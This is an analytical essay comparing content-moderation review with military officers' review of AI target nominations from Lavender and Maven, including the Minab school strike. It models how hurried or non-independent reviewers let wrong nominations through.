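For content moderation there are at least some audits, measured handling times and tests of agreement between reviewers. For either Lavender or Maven, no public source seems to give:

- the share of nominations that reviewers reject
- logs of how long they spend on each one
- audits of their approvals
- how often two analysts agree on the same nomination
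- the present precision of the software in the places where forces use it
- a list of the strikes in which AI played a part.

The rejection rate would be especially useful, because together with the software's precision it sets a minimum on wrong approvals:

share of nominations wrongly approved ≥ share that are wrong − share that reviewers reject.

If 10% of Lavender's nominations were wrong and officers rejected 2% of all nominations, then they approved at least 8% in error. The figure would be higher if some of the rejected people were militants. A high rejection rate would be less conclusive, since reviewers might be rejecting correct nominations.

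The reported 90% accuracy of Lavender is the closest thing to a published audit, but it doesn't measure whether officers caught the software's mistakes. The US military investigates some strikes after reports of civilian harm, and Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the resulting assessments. Like appeals in content moderation, these assessments usually begin with a complaint, so they miss wrong approvals that nobody reported or that never led to a strike.

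Such investigations may not even establish whether software was involved. On 2 February 2024 a US air strike killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and the military later sent his family condolences. Central Command's technology chief had said that the command was using computer vision to find possible threats during that period, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A spokesperson later told Airwars that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in choosing this target. Yet The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Central Command did not know whether AI was used in that round of strikes. If the command keeps no record of which nominations came from software, it can't calculate how often its analysts reject those nominations.

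Secrecy explains some of the gaps. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, and an enemy could learn something from a list of rejected targets. An overall rejection rate or a median handling time would reveal much less. The army could also measure review outside real operations by adding nominations it knows are wrong to an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon and counting how many the 20 people accept.

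## Which findings carry over from moderation to targeting

Armed forces have published no audits of their target reviewers, so predictions about those reviewers have to come from elsewhere. Content moderation suggests six predictions, and each should carry over only if its cause is also present in target review.

The last column of the table compares each prediction with what is public about Lavender, Maven and the 2026 war with Iran. "Silent" means that no public evidence settles the matter. A *wrong nomination* names a person or place that isn't a lawful target.

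| Prediction | Cause in moderation | Present in targeting? | Military record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review shrinks to the quickest checkable cue | Hurry, and managers who accept the shortcut | Reportedly, with Lavender | Consistent for Lavender, silent for Maven |
| The action with the fewest steps wins | Quotas, and actions that take unequal effort | Unknown | Silent |
| Overall accuracy looks good while wrong nominations pass | Most flags are right, and one score covers both kinds of mistake | Where the software's precision is high | Consistent |
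| Reviewers split on ambiguous cases and unfamiliar languages | Missing context, and reviewers who don't know the dialect | Probably | Silent |
| Items ranked as minor get the least scrutiny | Too few reviewers for the queue | Reportedly, with Lavender | Consistent |
| A weak human step is later cut because it adds little | Employers compare rushed people with software | Partly | Silent |

None of the six is marked contrary, which is less impressive than it sounds, because a record this thin could hardly contradict anything.

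### Predictions that fit the record

Reviewers who are short of time tend to check whatever is quickest. One moderator in India, for example, deleted every highlighted word on her supervisor's orders. Highlighting alone didn't have this effect on Snapchat's moderators, so the more likely cause is time pressure combined with a manager who accepts the shortcut.

Both were reportedly present with Lavender. The officer who spent 20 seconds per name checked only that the target was male, and the army didn't require more. There is no comparable evidence for Maven. The American targeter who kept clicking "accept" may have been looking at obvious tanks.

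The prediction about accuracy follows from how quality scores are calculated. When the software is usually right, an inattentive reviewer who goes along with it also scores well. The prediction therefore applies to targeting wherever most nominations are right, as Lavender's reportedly were, and nobody separately counts how many wrong nominations the reviewers reject.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If the school in Minab had been the only mistake among 1,000, the reviewers would have been 99.9% accurate on a day when they approved a strike that killed more than 150 people. The Arms Control Association reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and claimed that every one was a legitimate military target, although news organisations had documented the destruction of civilian facilities.

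Careless approval would be easier to spot if the software made many mistakes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites 2024 Defense Department data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. If this means that about 40% of Maven's identifications were wrong, an auditor would probably have noticed an analyst who accepted them all.

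The third match is that items ranked as minor get less scrutiny. When moderators can't review everything, platforms put the most harmful posts first, and the rest may never be reviewed. Officers who used Lavender similarly said they checked its targets quickly because most of the people on the list were of low importance.

Neglecting low-priority cases mostly leads to missed violations in moderation but wrong approvals in targeting. A minor post that nobody reviews usually stays up, whereas the army could bomb a junior suspect whom hardly anyone had checked. Junior fighters are probably also harder to tell apart from civilians in the data than known commanders are. If so, the officers did the least checking on the cases the software most often got wrong.

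The Lavender evidence for all three matches comes from one article, which Abraham published in 2024, before this comparison. It would have been easy to choose predictions that fit the officers' testimony, and moderation could have supported different ones. For instance, hurried Facebook moderators reportedly left doubtful posts up, which could have suggested that hurried officers would leave doubtful suspects alone. A match with Lavender is therefore weak confirmation, and three matches are not much stronger than one because they rely on the same few officers' accounts.

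A fairer test needs facts that outsiders don't have yet. The Pentagon's report on Minab may contain some, but senior officials intend to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. If the report gives the time each reviewer spent on the site and the files each one opened, anyone who had written down predictions beforehand could check them, although leaks to the press have already spoiled part of this test.

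### Predictions that nobody can check yet

An Indian audio moderator never recommended demotion because it took four steps instead of two. Target reviewers face a similar choice between accepting a nomination, rejecting it and asking for more intelligence. Accepting apparently takes one click in Maven. If rejecting requires a written reason, and getting a new photograph requires a request to another office, a hurried analyst has a motive to accept. But the number of steps each option takes isn't public, and an analyst with half an hour per target would hardly care about two extra clicks.

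Something slightly similar happened before the Minab school strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relies mainly on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. This isn't evidence for the prediction, because although correcting the main database may have taken more work, the analyst may equally have lacked permission to change it or assumed that the two systems shared their data.

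Analysts are likely to disagree about ambiguous targets. Moderators often disagree when a rule depends on intent, and some of Meta's mistakes in Arabic may have happened because reviewers didn't know the dialect. An analyst may have to decide whether a civil defence worker belongs to an armed group, or what a slang word means in an intercepted call. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) notes that many states recognise how hard it is to train software to identify civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting, or people who are wounded or surrendering. Human analysts would presumably disagree about some of these cases too.

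No army seems to have published how often its analysts agree. Even if one did, a figure from live operations could mislead, because reviewers who can see that their colleagues have already said "military" will agree with them more often than they would alone. At Minab, according to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high from one stage to the next. A useful test would hide the first analyst's answer from the second.

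The prediction that weak human review will later disappear is based on Meta's experience with moderation. Its contractors set quotas that left moderators tens of seconds per post, and Meta then found that software made 13% fewer mistakes than people. If the quotas caused some of those mistakes, rushing the moderators helped make the case for reducing human review.

The first half of this sequence has a military parallel. One officer who used Lavender reportedly said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. An army that believed him could save time by removing him, and time matters more to an army than wages do. Some senior officers already want or expect fewer human decisions, including the Israeli intelligence commander who wrote about a "human bottleneck" and the American general who thinks all of this will be automated.

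American rules might not prevent the military from removing human reviewers from target nomination. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers weapon systems but not software that only helps to develop targets. DiNapoli concludes that an American system for nominating targets would have no public rules of its own unless it was part of a weapon. The formal barrier to removing a person is therefore lower for nominating a target than for firing on it.

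An army may want to remove a review, but no public account describes one doing so because the reviewers added little. DiNapoli's example of the C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets, is about the closest. Its operator has a very short time to press a button, and the gun can also fire on its own. The rockets arrive too fast for much human judgement, so the example is a poor guide to a list of names that officers could review for days.

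The Pentagon cut one human check before the war with Iran, reducing Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to The New Indian Express. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes the wider cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". If she is right, the team lost its staff because of the leadership's priorities, not because anyone had shown that its reviews were ineffective.

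### Differences that favour more careful review

Death is final, so a target reviewer has a stronger reason to be careful than a moderator who knows that an appeal can correct some mistakes. This pushes towards better review, at least if the reviewer believes their decision matters. But an army can't learn of mistaken killings from successful appeals by the victims, as a platform can learn of its mistakes from users' appeals, so it has to look for them itself.

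Officers also have training and legal duties that moderators lack. The law of war requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, argues that if an army's own choice of AI shortens the time for verification, the army can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Training may help too, since West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as young members of the public.

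Trained people still misidentify targets. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. She also points to confirmation bias, the habit of reading unclear evidence as support for what one already believes. She blames it for two American strikes that were carried out without a queue of AI nominations and killed at least 42 people in 2015 and ten in 2021.

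The Vincennes case can't settle whether military crews trust machines too much or too little, because two accounts of it conflict. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's system correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its output. Crootof writes that the system displayed the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew believed it. In both accounts, a trained crew misidentified the airliner.

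Legal duty is also a weaker incentive than it sounds. Crootof points out that nobody is criminally liable for a war crime unless somebody acted wilfully, so an honest mistake usually goes unpunished, whereas a moderator can lose a bonus over a few wrong decisions in a sample of 50. Rank can make review more careful or less, because subordinates have to follow a conscientious commander's standards but also an order to hurry.

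Target review's clearest advantage over moderation is its smaller volume. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, far fewer than the 1,500 items that a single moderator in India might face in one shift. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each could give every target 28 minutes, although they also spent time on an unknown number of candidates they rejected. Even so, the size of the queue would be a much weaker explanation for 20-second reviews of targets than of moderated posts.

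A small volume of work doesn't help if the staff shrinks or the work arrives all at once. Before the attack on Iran, the military reportedly had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. If that meant five 12-hour days, the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team could have spent 3.6 minutes on each target, compared with 36 minutes if the original ten had split the work. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

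### Differences that make mistakes more likely or harder to find

Auditors can usually check a moderator's decision by looking at the post again. Investigators may never learn the truth about a military target, because the strike destroys evidence and the attacker controls much of what remains. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's count for 2025 left out everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. If any of them were civilians, the official total is too low.

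This makes wrong approvals easier to miss and weakens claims that software has improved matters. Bo asks how anyone can compare AI's errors with people's when there are no statistics on human errors in targeting. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* raises a related problem about general-purpose models in policing. You can calculate an error rate when the right answer is settled in advance, as with an image label, but a free-form analysis has no such answer. A model's written case for attacking a building is much closer to a free-form analysis than to an image label.

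Opponents also try to deceive the software, as people who post prohibited material do, but soldiers have their lives at stake. Crootof describes a test in which eight US Marines got past a system trained to recognise them. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

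Camouflage has little direct effect on wrong nominations, because the targets it hides never reach the reviewer. Decoys cause wrong nominations, and fighters who live among civilians and share their habits might too. Deception also makes old test results less reliable. Software that was 90% accurate in October may do worse in December, after the enemy has changed how it uses phones, and reviewers may still trust the October figure.

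Missing a real enemy has its own cost, since the fighter whom an officer wrongly rejects may go on to kill people. Suppose that approving a wrong nomination is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, and that *p* is the probability that the nomination is right. Approving risks a loss of *k*(1 − *p*) and rejecting risks a loss of *p*, so approving is the smaller risk when

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

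If wrongly approving a nomination is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the officer should approve any nomination that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad, the officer should be at least 90% certain that the nomination is right. An army that attacks based only on Lavender's 90% figure is treating the death of a wrongly listed man, and of any family killed with him, as no more than nine times as bad as letting one fighter go, usually a junior one.

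This difference favours approval, so some of what looks like careless review could be deliberate policy. But the formula leaves out the option of looking for longer, which is often available and does much less harm than either mistake. The law also limits how far an army may make this trade. And the trade doesn't always exist, because a missile that hits the wrong house has also missed the enemy. Crootof reports that special operations missions in Afghanistan succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often.

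### Whether later reviews catch the mistake

A defender of military practice could accept most of this and still reject the comparison. They could argue that the analyst who confirms a nomination is only the first of several people to review it, and that the lawyers and commander who follow each have a professional duty to get it right. A 20-second first check would then be a poor measure of the whole process.

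DiNapoli makes a version of this argument, in which people can control a system by designing and testing it, operating it, and supervising it, and less involvement in one requires more in the others. He doesn't think a person has to re-examine everything the machine examined, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. He would not count an operator who presses the button by reflex as a source of control. But a quick first check might be acceptable if the testing before it and the supervision after it were thorough.

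American practice includes such later checks. Military lawyers scrutinise the list of planned targets, and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Later checks help more when they are more independent of the earlier ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 70% of wrong nominations. If two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, 49% of wrong nominations (0.7 × 0.7) get past both. If the second reviewer just repeats the first one's answer, 70% still get through, even though the file looks better checked.

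Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Write *m* for the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer misses when working alone, and *c* for the share of cases in which the second reviewer simply adopts the first one's answer. Then

share passing both = *m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*).

The table applies this to longer chains, in which one rejection is enough to stop a nomination.

| Number of reviewers | All independent | Each copies the previous answer half the time | Each always copies |
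|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% | 70% |

Five independent reviewers would together stop most wrong nominations, even though each is rather bad at catching them. But reviewers who rely on the same machine output are not independent. If the software has matched a phone to the wrong man, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who read its summary will all see the same wrong name.

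Keeping reviewers apart doesn't fully solve this. Suppose half of the wrong nominations are fairly easy to catch, and a reviewer working alone misses 40% of them. Everyone misses the other half, because nothing in those files could reveal the mistake. The average miss rate is still 70%. Two reviewers working separately would both miss 58% of the wrong nominations, and five would all miss just over 50%. Past a certain point, more readers of the same file add almost nothing, and catching more mistakes takes another source of information.

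Minab seems to have been a failure of this kind. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders reportedly reviewed the site, and all of them worked from its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, and the school had its own website, but none of this was in the record the reviewers used.

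Some staff were also relying on a check that may not have existed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports officials' claim that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. A reviewer who assumes that another layer has checked the facts has less reason to check them, even if nobody made that check part of the layer's function.

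Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI, because human analysts built the target list over many years and failed to update it. An official cited by KEYT, an American television station, also traced the failures back years. If they are right, the shared source of error was a human record, not a machine's output. Minab would then be weaker evidence about AI but just as relevant to layered review, which fails in the same way whether a person or a machine made the first mistake.

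Software could make the layers of review less independent of each other. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model both to rank targets and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft is reading an argument for the strike, produced by the same system that ranked the target and based on the same data.

One disaster can't show how often layers fail together. Reviewers may have removed dozens of wrong targets from the same list, and outsiders would never hear of them. The details also come second-hand, from officials familiar with the inquiry.

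The remedies under discussion mostly add a new source of information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some experts hope automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Palantir has reportedly built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A public map could have helped at Minab because it doesn't come from the targeting database. But if reviewers start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a site is military, they will check less themselves, which will undo some of the gain.

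An army could use an exercise to measure how independent its reviewers are. It would include 100 nominations it knows are wrong and show the second reviewer the first one's answer for only half of them. If the second reviewer approves far more of the mistakes when the first answer is visible, the army should hide that answer in real operations too. If the second reviewer misses about as many either way, hiding the answer won't help, and the army should give that reviewer a different file.
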